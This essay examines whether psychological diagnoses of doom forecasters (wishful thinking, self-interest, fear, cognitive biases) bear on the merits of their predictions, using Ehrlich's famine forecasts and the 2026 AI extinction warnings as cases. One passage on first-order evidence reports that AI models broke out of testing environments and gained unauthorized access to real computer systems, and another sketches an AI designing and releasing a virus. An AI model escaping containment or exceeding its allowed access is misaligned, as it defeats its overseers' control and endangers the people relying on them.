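# Psychological explanations of doom prediction and the merits of the predictions

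## Doom predictions and the psychological reply

A doom prediction is a forecast, certain or probabilistic, of a catastrophe for a whole society or for humanity. Religious prophets, biologists worried about population and, more recently, people who build artificial intelligence have made such forecasts. Someone who doubts a forecast can dispute the evidence for it, but doubters often explain the forecaster instead, saying that he is frightened, half wants the world to end, has something to sell or reasons badly. Such an explanation is a diagnosis, meaning a claim that someone holds or voices the prediction because of a psychological cause and not because of good evidence. The merits of the prediction are the evidence and arguments that bear on whether the event will happen.

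On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked in AI research for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. In the same thread, he wrote, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He put the date at the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above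 10 percent. The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Constantin (2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

Many commentators answered the warning by explaining the people who gave it.

This kind of reply did not begin with AI. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the prologue: "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." The prologue forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. By 1970 Ehrlich was predicting that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death within the next ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably,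 his legacy isn’t*. The book sold 3 million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* some 20 times.

Famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted never came. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, recalls that detractors called him a "prophet of doom," and Stanford Magazine mentions critics who saw a "Chicken Little alarmist." Both labels describe a type of person and leave out the food supply. After Ehrlich died in March 2026, the Washington Examiner's obituary, *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, also offered causes for his predictions, saying that he had become "a professional misanthrope" and that the work paid well. That explanation may be right, but the food supply proved the forecast wrong, and it would have done so whatever Ehrlich's temperament or pay.

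Ehrlich warned that nothing could prevent a large rise in the death rate, so a decade without one refuted him. Hubinger gave a probability, so a decade without the event he warned of would not refute him.

### What a critic can attack

A critic of a doom prediction may dispute the predicted event, the argument for it, or the reliability of the person predicting it. In September 2026 critics did all three, sometimes together. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, which is a view about the event. LeCun also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded," which is a view about Amodei's state of mind. Someone could accept either view and reject the other, because a person's state of mind doesn't determine whether his prediction is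 true.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon's argument, which was more specific than the headlines. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He added that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. A critic can dispute any step of this argument, for instance by arguing that the companies could agree to slow down together, so the pressure is not inevitable.

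The security writer Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, disputes a different step. Hamiel objects that forecasts of extinction within a few years assume AI that rapidly improves itself, that there is no evidence of this today, and that the forecasters seldom explain how the killing would happen. It is fair to ask for a mechanism. The claim of no evidence is harder to accept, because a week earlier Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) had described large gains over the past year in AI's ability to speed up AI research. Even if the objection succeeds, it defeats only one argument for the conclusion, and there may be others. Axios listed AI-designed biological weapons among the feared paths to catastrophe, and a person can use AI to design a weapon without the AI improving itself.

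Most readers of Coxon's post couldn't check it and had to rely on Coxon's word. The editors at Axios conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise," but still thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. This is an appeal to testimony, so its strength depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

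Coxon's best-known sentence, though, is about what his colleagues believe, and he is well placed to report that because he has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, is careful to separate this report from the prediction itself in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He flatly rejects extinction by 2030 but credits Coxon with showing outsiders what people at the two companies are thinking. He also objects to the attacks on Coxon's character, including a thread that cast him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial that sets Coxon beside Ehrlich, loses the distinction. It opens by attributing to Coxon the words "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." This wording omits the people who earnestly believe it, which turns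 a report about colleagues into a direct claim about the world.

An attack on a witness matters more the more a listener relies on the witness's word. Readers who have the whole argument can test it no matter who wrote it, but if they have only the assurance of someone who has seen the models, facts about that person are relevant. Coxon told reporters that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation; he still held equity in OpenAI, as Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) notes. Those facts should make a listener somewhat more willing to believe him, but they should affect the listener's estimate of the probability of extinction only if it depends on his word.

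### Causes and reasons

Assessing a psychological explanation of a doom prediction requires distinguishing a cause of believing something from a reason for believing it. Suppose a woman on her way to the airport becomes convinced that she left the iron on. She is anxious before every journey, which explains why the thought came and why it persists. Her anxiety is a cause of her belief but not a reason for it, because it has no connection with the state of the iron. If she also remembers setting the iron down hot when the taxi arrived, that memory is both a reason for her belief and a cause of it, since it helps to keep the belief going. Finding one cause of a belief therefore does not show that the person has no reasons for it, nor does it settle whether the belief is true.

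The reasons a warning spreads are also separate from its merits. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 as nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. A better argument can't plausibly explain a hundredfold increase since February. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centers had prepared an audience, and that the post may have set off an "availability cascade," Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. If this explanation is right, the size of Coxon's audience is not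 evidence that he was more credible than Sharma, or that either of them was wrong.

Concluding that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim only by its origin. Origins are sometimes good evidence, which is why travelers trust a station master about the trains more than they trust a stranger on the platform. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists showed dismayingly little interest in where the extinction claims came from, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. It is reasonable to question that assumption by asking about origins, but it is a fallacy to treat the answer as settling whether the technology is dangerous.

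### Three kinds of diagnosis

Some diagnoses are *motivational*, meaning that they explain a prediction by what the forecaster wants or stands to gain. One example is the remark that Ehrlich's misanthropy "paid pretty well." Some critics who offer such diagnoses grant that the forecaster is sincere but think the desire or interest shaped the belief. Others say the forecaster doesn't believe the prediction at all, as when they call a warning marketing.

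*Emotional* diagnoses attribute doom predictions to fear, despair or low mood. A researcher who has slept badly for months and dreads the news each morning may come to rate every bad outcome as more likely than he would have a year earlier, even with no new information. He doesn't benefit from this and would be glad to stop.

*Cognitive* diagnoses attribute doom predictions to an error of judgment that a calm and disinterested person could also make. In Hamiel's example, someone who has watched many films about murderous robots finds the scenario easy to picture and mistakes that ease for a sign that it is likely.

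The borders between these kinds of explanation are not sharp. Misanthropy, for example, is hard to classify, because dislike of humanity might act as a wish to see it punished or as a lasting pessimism about its prospects. But the kinds call for different evidence. If an interest explains the belief, the belief should weaken when the interest goes away. A cognitive explanation gives no reason to expect this, because a person who has misjudged a probability will go on misjudging it after he no longer has money at stake.

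### What a diagnosis could defeat

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, use the term "defeater" for new information that takes away a person's justification for a belief. If a neighbor of the woman in the taxi goes into her kitchen, finds the iron cold and unplugged, and calls to tell her, he gives her a *rebutting defeater*, which is evidence that the claim is false. If her sister calls instead and points out that the scene she remembers, with the hot iron and the waiting taxi, happened last month, the sister gives her an *undercutting defeater*, which is evidence that the grounds for the claim do not support it. This leaves open whether the claim is false, since the sister has not seen the iron and it may still be on.

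*First-order evidence* is evidence about the predicted event itself. For Ehrlich's forecast it included harvests and birth rates. For Coxon's it includes the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. People disagree about how much those incidents reveal about extinction, but they are facts about the machines. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. Suppose the woman in the taxi learns that the pill she took last night muddles the memory. She now has a reason to trust her memory less, but she has learned nothing about the iron itself. Nor has she found a particular mistake, as she did when her sister called, and her memory may be accurate.

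A diagnosis of a forecaster is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust the forecaster's judgment. It does not by itself rebut the forecast, because a forecaster's fear or greed is not a fact about famine or machines. At most it undercuts the forecast by weakening the reason to believe it, though this can matter a good deal. Suppose a reader takes extinction seriously only because Hubinger puts it above 10 percent, and someone shows that the figure came from dread. She should then set the figure aside and rely on the rest of her evidence. That evidence might still support a probability of 10 percent or more, since losing a reason to believe in the danger does not give her a reason to doubt it.

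All this assumes that the diagnosis is correct, which is harder to check than the iron, because anyone can go and look at an iron. A diagnosis claims that a belief has a psychological cause and that good evidence does not account for it. Critics usually argue for the first claim and assume the second. A passenger who is too frightened to board an ordinary flight has a phobia, but her fear would be sensible if the plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Her racing heart and her wish to go home would be the same either way, so an observer who does not know the odds cannot tell which case it is. Hubinger's estimate of the risk to humanity is also about one in ten. Anyone who attributes it to fear seems to have already decided that the evidence does not support it, which is the matter in dispute. We should therefore ask of every psychological explanation of a doom prediction whether it bears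 on the danger at all, and whether anyone can establish it without first deciding how great the danger is.

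## Wishful thinking and self-interest as explanations

Wishful thinking means believing something because one wants it to be true. Hardly anyone wants a famine, let alone human extinction, so critics who explain doom predictions this way usually mean that the forecaster wants either something good that would follow the catastrophe or some satisfaction from predicting it.

Religious prophecy is the easier case to explain as wishful thinking. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the sociologist James Hughes defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will replace it, with a redeemer who casts down the wicked and raises up the righteous. Anyone who counts himself among the righteous has a reason to hope for this. Hughes finds very few movements that foretold an end with nothing beyond it. Even in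 Ragnarok, the Norse myth in which gods and humans are defeated and the earth perishes, a new earth appears and the surviving gods live on it in peace. Hughes thinks this is because a promise of something better motivates people far more than a guaranteed bad end.

Someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone does not expect to gain anything afterwards. If wishful thinking explains the prediction, they must get what they want from making it or from living in expectation of it.

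### What a forecaster might want

A person might predict doom because he wants to feel important. If he believes he knows that history is about to end and his neighbors don't, he can feel more significant than he did before. The historian Richard Landes, interviewed in Beliefnet's *Marking the Millennium* (1999), called millennialism "very heady" and said that it leads to megalomania.

A forecaster might want vindication. Believers in a coming reign of justice expect people who profit from injustice to get what they deserve, and a forecaster who has been mocked may look forward to his critics having to admit that he was right. For that, the event has to happen and some of them have to survive it. Mass famine would have vindicated Ehrlich in this way, but extinction would leave nobody to admit that Hubinger was right.

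The role of rescuer, by contrast, requires a danger that people can still avert. Hughes distinguishes Christian millennialists by how much they think depends on human action. Premillennialists expect everything to get worse until Christ returns and generally think that nobody can change this, so believers can only save souls in the meantime. Post-millennialists think that people must first build a righteous society themselves. We should expect would-be rescuers to prefer warnings that disaster will come unless people act, such as Coxon's, to unconditional ones, such as Ehrlich's prologue.

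Finally, a person who predicts doom might want history to have a meaning. In *The Apocalyptic Imagination*, the historian and psychoanalyst Charles Strozier uses the word "endism" for locating oneself in a story about the future. Someone who believes he lives near the end of history can see past events as leading up to it and his own life as part of the story.

These wishes are plausible, but a critic can too easily choose among them after seeing the prediction. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who predict that machines will let us escape death put the date within their own expected lifespan. Kelly reasonably suspects a bias towards optimism, since those people want to be alive when it happens. Someone who expects machines to kill him would want the date to be late. If wishes were guiding Coxon, who is 27, we would expect him to put extinction a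 century away, but he put it at the end of the decade. A critic can reply that Coxon wants to live at the climax of history, but if early and late dates both count as wishful, we can't tell from the date whether a wish produced it.

### Freud's definition of an illusion

Sigmund Freud gave the best-known account of belief as wish fulfilment in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), a short book about religion. He calls a belief an illusion when a wish is a prominent part of its motivation, whether or not the belief is true. Aristotle's belief that vermin grow out of dung was an error but not an illusion, because nobody wished it to be true. Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India was both an error and an illusion, because he wanted it to be true.

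Freud concedes that an illusion need not be false. A poor girl may have the illusion that a prince will come for her, and he notes that this has occasionally happened. So a doom prediction could be an illusion in Freud's sense and still come true. Freud treats religion the same way, declining to assess whether its doctrines are true.

He does, however, also question whether religious beliefs are true. It would be very nice, he writes, if there were a God, a moral order and a life after death, but it is "very odd" that this is all just as we should wish it. The world was not made to suit us, so a belief that fits our wishes exactly deserves some suspicion. This argument has force against belief in heaven but very little against a forecast of extinction, which is nearly the opposite of what people wish for. Because the critic has to search for a less obvious wish, such as the wish to matter,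 the match between wish and belief is no longer odd.

### The comparison with religious myth

Critics of AI doom predictions often argue that they retell an old religious story. Hughes made the comparison in detail in 2008. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the name "Singularity" to the point when machines smarter than humans make the future unpredictable, and he expected such machines by 2023. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the Singularity in 2045 and thinks people will merge with the machines. Some writers call this the "techno-rapture," after the Christian belief that God will take away the righteous before the world's final sufferings. Hughes also finds a parallel to damnation. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that an entity which fails to keep up with its neighbors "is likely to be eaten," and that humans who stay too long on Earth may meet this fate.

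Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, drew the same parallel at a British debate described in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026). She added that in most AI stories a new order emerges from the destruction. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that the dangers of AI are real whatever religious language people use about them. The two disagree less than it seems, because Singler had said that her subject was how people describe the danger, not whether it exists.

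A religious story can explain a forecaster's belief only if it reached him and shaped what he thinks, and a likeness between two plots doesn't show that. Ben Jones warns in *Apocalypse without God* (2022) against such spurious connections, where a scholar reads into a text an influence that isn't there. The likeness is also incomplete, because Coxon's forecast has only the dead, without the saved, the damned and the better world to come that are in Kurzweil's.

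Hughes makes the comparison without dismissing the dangers. In the abstract of his chapter, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he writes that awareness of these biases helps to separate grounded assessments of risk from their "psycho-cultural baggage." His best example is the Year 2000 bug. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had written years with two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. Some Christians saw a portent of the End Times, and other people bought generators, guns and food, or urged a return to nineteenth-century life. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of engineers learned to repair the old software, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Many analysts credit the repairs for the uneventful start of 2000, though others still dispute whether so much spending was necessary. The survivalists fit the millennial pattern closely,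 but their psychology had no bearing on whether the software was flawed, which engineers could check by reading the code.

Hughes also thinks that millennial feeling can be too weak. Writing twelve years before the Covid-19 pandemic, he suggested that apocalyptic fears had helped to draw American money towards bioterrorism defence and away from likelier threats such as pandemic flu, and that governments perhaps felt too little apocalyptic anxiety about new infectious diseases.

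### Who gains from a warning

Money and reputation are easier to understand as motives than a wish for the end of the world. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who cofounded the research team Google Brain, listed both as motives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He wanted to explain why people who understand AI warn of human extinction, an outcome he thinks owes more to science fiction than to science.

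Ng says that companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those that publish their models for anyone to use. He says some entrepreneurs have also used the danger of their product to attract investors, reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening people is also an easy way to get attention. It lets a company present itself as a savior by offering the one safe product, and lets a legislator do the same by proposing the law that will protect everyone. People who sell help with regulatory compliance also benefit from more regulation. Ng says that a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, had a conflict of interest of this kind.

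Ng then describes how people might talk themselves into alarmism. He says he has seen people start with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and grow more alarmist. In his account, they then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before, a tendency psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

This part of the letter is the most useful for a psychological explanation because it allows the forecaster to be sincere. An executive who talks up a danger he doesn't believe in has no belief to explain. But a researcher who voiced a mild worry in 2023, was invited to conferences and now expects the worst may believe what he says. It would be hard to show that the attention changed his mind, though, because AI improved enormously over the same years, which is also a reason to become more worried. Ng gives no cases or figures that would distinguish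 the two explanations. He also admits that the motives behind any particular person's actions "are hard to guess," and says he therefore prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

The charge of self-interest became much more common in September 2026, after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks whether the warnings are hype to draw in investment, and says that the people who profit from AI are probably the same people who would profit from spending on AI safety. She also reports that AI stocks had fallen during that week's alarm, so the warnings were not exciting investors, if that was their purpose.

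But Lennard's argument doesn't depend on the hype theory. Whatever the executives believe, she argues, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm that AI already does, and it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She may well be right that it is convenient, but a convenient claim can still be true. There is also a simpler explanation for the timing. Coxon's post had gone viral only days before, and any executive in the industry would have faced questions about it. As Lennard herself notes, heads of the major AI companies had already signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

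Ball thinks the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He says Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, which implies that anything they build must be terribly dangerous. He adds that the companies now seem to believe it themselves. This changes the accusation from marketing to vanity, which is again the wish for importance.

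Ball also notes that the warnings are old, citing *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. The book predates both OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, so neither company's interests can explain where the prediction came from, though they might explain why its executives repeat it.

Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, blames ideology. She grants that individual whistleblowers may have various motives, but argues that a set of beliefs about improving humanity through technology pervades the industry, and she asks why companies that expect extinction don't simply shut their systems down. Coxon answered that each company believes a competitor would carry on. But according to the beliefs Wallens describes, technology will bring immortality, superintelligence and a future among the stars. Someone who badly wants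 these things has a motive to think AI will turn out well, so the beliefs explain enthusiasm for building it better than the fear that it will kill everyone.

### Warners who gave something up

A few people have given up pay or position and gone on warning, which provides a rough test of the charge of self-interest.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about its dangers. He still took those dangers seriously three years later, when he told the BBC that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable," as Ball reports. His reason for resigning also counts against the industry-interest charge, because it suggests that working for Google made it harder for him to warn people, whereas a company that profited from talk of extinction should have had every reason to let him talk.

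Coxon's case is less clear, because he gave up his unvested equity in Anthropic but kept his stake in OpenAI. He could still gain if frightening talk attracts investors, and he could lose if it leads to a slowdown. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably had vested stock, so leaving cost them less. She also reports that Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in the future. He would have left that out if he had only wanted to make the most damaging accusation he could.

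Giving up money is good evidence against a financial motive. It doesn't rule out the other motives on Ng's list, and it may even serve them, since Coxon was unknown before he resigned and famous two days later. Sacrifice also doesn't show that someone is right. Hughes recounts that medieval French peasants left their fields to follow would-be John the Baptists, a considerable sacrifice that shows only that they were sincere.

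### Whether warning people earns their respect

Ng assumes that warnings bring rewards. The psychologist Pascal Boyer and the anthropologist Nora Parren tested a version of this assumption in five online studies of Americans, reported in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (2015). They showed people two nearly identical descriptions of a product, supposedly by different authors, and asked which author was more competent. Only one description mentioned a danger. For a trek in the Amazon, one description mentioned leeches that cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colorful birds and flowers.

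After the researchers removed people who answered too fast to have read the texts, the first study had 111 participants. Of these, 73 percent chose the author who mentioned the leeches and 22 percent chose the other one. The split was 69 to 26 for a computer program that might damage the hard disk, and 56 to 41 for a stew that turns bitter if it simmers too long. Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a chance level of one third, because participants could also answer "don't know." Hardly anyone did, so an even split is the fairer comparison, and by that standard the stew result is unimpressive but the other two are still strong.

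A general preference for bad news did not explain the result. When the rival author made a complaint that involved no danger, such as that the Amazon is the poorest region of Brazil, about 71 percent still preferred the author who mentioned leeches. In another study, the effect appeared for a washing machine that could ruin delicate clothes, but not for two other products where people had seen little difference in danger between the texts.

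The last two studies narrow the finding. When 69 people read one description at a time and rated its usefulness out of seven, the first description they read scored about the same whether it mentioned a danger (5.4) or not (5.5). A warning helped its author only when readers could compare that author with someone who had given no warning. When the researchers asked about other qualities, participants still judged the author who gave a warning to be more competent, but also less pleasant.

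So a forecaster of doom can probably expect some respect, at least while others are telling the public not to worry. That makes Ng's story more credible, but Boyer and Parren studied listeners, and a warning can earn someone respect even if that isn't why they gave it. The dangers in the study were also trivial, though Boyer and Parren guess that worse ones would have at least as strong an effect if people believed in them. They also speculate that someone who gives false warnings may keep the reputation they gained, because people rarely test information about danger. For example, people who stay away from a river after a warning about leeches don't find out that it had none. This seems especially relevant to doom predictions.

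### Denial in the face of a threat

Direct experiments on wishful thinking suggest the opposite. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with a total of 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory watched a striped patch flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. On some trials a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock to the wrist within the next eight seconds, and on others a right tilt did. Participants' answers did not affect the chance of a shock, and they earned money for accuracy, so they had good reason to report what they saw. They were right 72.3 percent of the time when the tilt meant no shock and 68.6 percent of the time when it meant a possible shock.

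Three further experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task. Across the first four experiments, people identified 78.1 percent of safe patterns correctly and 69.8 percent of threatening ones. This tendency to miss what they didn't want to see was stronger when the pattern was hard to make out. Raising the payment for a correct answer, in one experiment from 5 pence to £10, did not reduce it, except among people who could check their answer by counting dots and did so.

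The researchers had started from a simple model in which a person trades the comfort of a false belief against its costs. In the model, the amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

where σ is how much dread weighs on the person, q is the chance of harm once the bad pattern has appeared, Z is how bad the harm would be, M is the reward for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of fooling oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. Put human extinction into this formula and Z becomes enormous while λ stays small, because the evidence is so hard to read. Almost everyone should be in denial. But the data do not support that use of the formula. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious without a statistically significant change in their wishful thinking, and the reward for accuracy didn't work as the model said either. What survives is the effect of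 ambiguity, together with the finding that threats matter in particular. In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, the bias was about 14 percentage points when the researchers described the stakes as losses, and it slightly reversed when they described the same stakes as gains.

In these experiments, people were ordinarily less likely to believe in a prospect if it was unpleasant, which is a problem for anyone who calls doom predictions wishful thinking. According to Erdtsieck's announcement of the work for the University of Amsterdam, two of the researchers, Joël van der Weele and Jan Engelmann, see the same excess of hope in attitudes to climate change and in people who avoid doctors. That is an extrapolation from experiments with striped patches, but it is consistent with the direction of their results. A critic who says that Coxon believes in extinction because he wants to must suppose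 that some other wish, perhaps to be important or to be a rescuer, was stronger than his wish to live. That is possible, since Engelmann's participants could not prevent the shock and won no admiration for predicting it, whereas a forecaster may hope to prevent the disaster and be admired for the warning.

Unlike the average participant, some people in Engelmann and colleagues' study saw the threatening pattern more readily than the safe one. Each person's tendency was fairly stable, with a correlation of around 0.5 between the two halves of the trials. Among those who had found the instructions easy to follow, wishful thinking was weaker in people who said they habitually expect the worst. Psychologists call this habit defensive pessimism because it protects against disappointment. Forecasters of doom are a small, self-selected group and may come disproportionately from people like these,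 but expecting the worst to avoid disappointment is hardly the same as wishing for catastrophe.

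## Fear, low mood and errors of judgement as explanations

A forecaster who gains nothing from a catastrophe can still overestimate its likelihood. He may be frightened or depressed, or he may make one of the ordinary mistakes about probability that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2006), a draft chapter for the same volume as Hughes's, applies those studies to disasters that could kill most or all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky is himself a prominent forecaster of doom, and later co-wrote a book about AI called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He concedes in the chapter that nobody had yet run experiments on how people judge the risk of extinction, and nearly all the evidence he cites comes from people answering questions about something else.

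### Vivid examples and detailed stories

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This misleads them when examples are memorable for some reason other than being common. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, researchers found that such errors correlated strongly with how much two newspapers covered each cause of death (0.85 and 0.89).

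Hamiel attributes belief in AI extinction partly to films, which supply imaginary examples of an event nobody can remember. He points out that a good story needs something to go wrong, so fiction about AI tends to show disaster, and he thinks many viewers suspend their disbelief and never resume it. He adds that people who spread these forecasts mostly hear from others who agree with them. Some also fall into "audience capture," like the people Ng described, who grew more alarmist as they received attention. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about films twenty years earlier, after noticing journalists cite the *Terminator* series as if it were a historical precedent.

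This may well explain the opinions of someone who has learned about AI mainly from films. It is less convincing as an explanation of Hubinger's opinions, because he studies AI models for a living. People who dismiss the danger have seen the same films, and Hamiel gives no evidence that worried people have seen more of them. Availability can also make people too calm. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents refuse even heavily subsidized insurance and treat the floods they remember as the worst that could happen. By that reasoning, people should underestimate the risk of extinction, since nobody has lived through one.

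Detail can mislead people as well. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Of 88 undergraduates, 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as a more probable description of her than "bank teller." They had to be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims A and B,

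P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

and ranking the combination above one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Professionals commit it too. At a congress on forecasting, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and gave significantly higher figures. Of the experiments Yudkowsky cites, this comes closest to doom prediction, since the participants were professional analysts and the event was a grave international crisis.

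Suppose someone describes how an AI designs a virus, tricks a laboratory into making it and arranges its release in forty cities. Many people will find this story more plausible than the bare statement that an AI kills everyone, although it is less probable. A forecaster who bases his estimate on such a story will probably set it too high. But Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent covers every way in which AI could kill all humans within ten years, and people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several things will happen. With seven independent routes to disaster, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent.

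This complicates Hamiel's demand for a mechanism, because a forecaster who answers with a detailed scenario makes his forecast more persuasive but less likely to come true. Reassurances can have the same weakness. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them could be fatal.

### Feelings about a technology

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risks and benefits by an overall feeling that something is good or bad. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people received information that made a technology such as nuclear power seem riskier. They also came to think it less beneficial, although they had learned nothing about its benefits. The effect was stronger when they had to answer quickly. Financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks similarly, rating the ones they liked as both safer and more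 profitable. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, in line with economic theory.

A person who dislikes AI because it threatens her job might therefore come to think it more likely to kill everyone. If so, she should also expect little good from it, which offers a way to test the explanation. It does not seem to fit people who build AI while warning about extinction, because they presumably expect great benefits from it. Yudkowsky reports that when he first thought about AI, he expected more benefit from it than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. After working through the problems in detail he became worried, while his estimate of the benefits stayed much the same. He attributes his earlier calm to the affect heuristic. This is only one man's recollection, but it suggests that the heuristic once led someone who now predicts doom to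 overlook the danger.

### Believing bad news

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete tested whether people believe a claim more readily when it concerns a danger in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (2014). They wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. The hazard version might give the percentage of people harmed by doing something, and the benefit version the remaining percentage, who gain from it unharmed. Each of 202 American volunteers saw one version of each fact and rated its truth from 1 to 7. The hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. When the researchers repeated the study with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

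They then looked for the same imbalance in beliefs that had spread widely. Seven students read 220 urban legends from the internet and judged whether each described a hazard, a benefit or both. The students found a hazard 78 percent of the time and a benefit 24 percent of the time. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62 and 42 percent. Doom predictions would presumably have the same advantage over cheerful ones as they spread.

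This does more to explain the audience for warnings than the people who make them, although forecasters also read one another's warnings. In the larger study, people who saw the world as dangerous were slightly more inclined to believe claims about hazards in particular. The link was very weak (a standardized coefficient of 0.08), and Fessler and colleagues note that believing warnings might instead lead people to see the world as dangerous. None of the four studies looked at forecasters. A difference of less than half a point on a seven-point scale is also far too small to explain why anyone would believe that humanity is about to die out.

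Fessler and colleagues explain the bias by comparing the mind to a smoke detector. No detector can be perfect, so manufacturers accept false alarms over burnt toast to avoid missing a fire. Similarly, our ancestors lost more by ignoring a true warning than by heeding a false one, so natural selection favored people who believed warnings.

In *AI Apocalypse Redux* (2026), Michael Shermer, who founded Skeptic magazine, uses a version of this argument to explain apocalyptic thinking. He imagines an early hominin called Lucy who hears a rustle in the grass. She loses almost nothing by moving away if it is only the wind, but she may die if she stays and it is a predator. Shermer concludes that we descend from those who assumed the worst and inherited their "patternicity," a tendency to find meaningful patterns even in noise. His examples include people who see the Virgin Mary in a grilled cheese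 sandwich.

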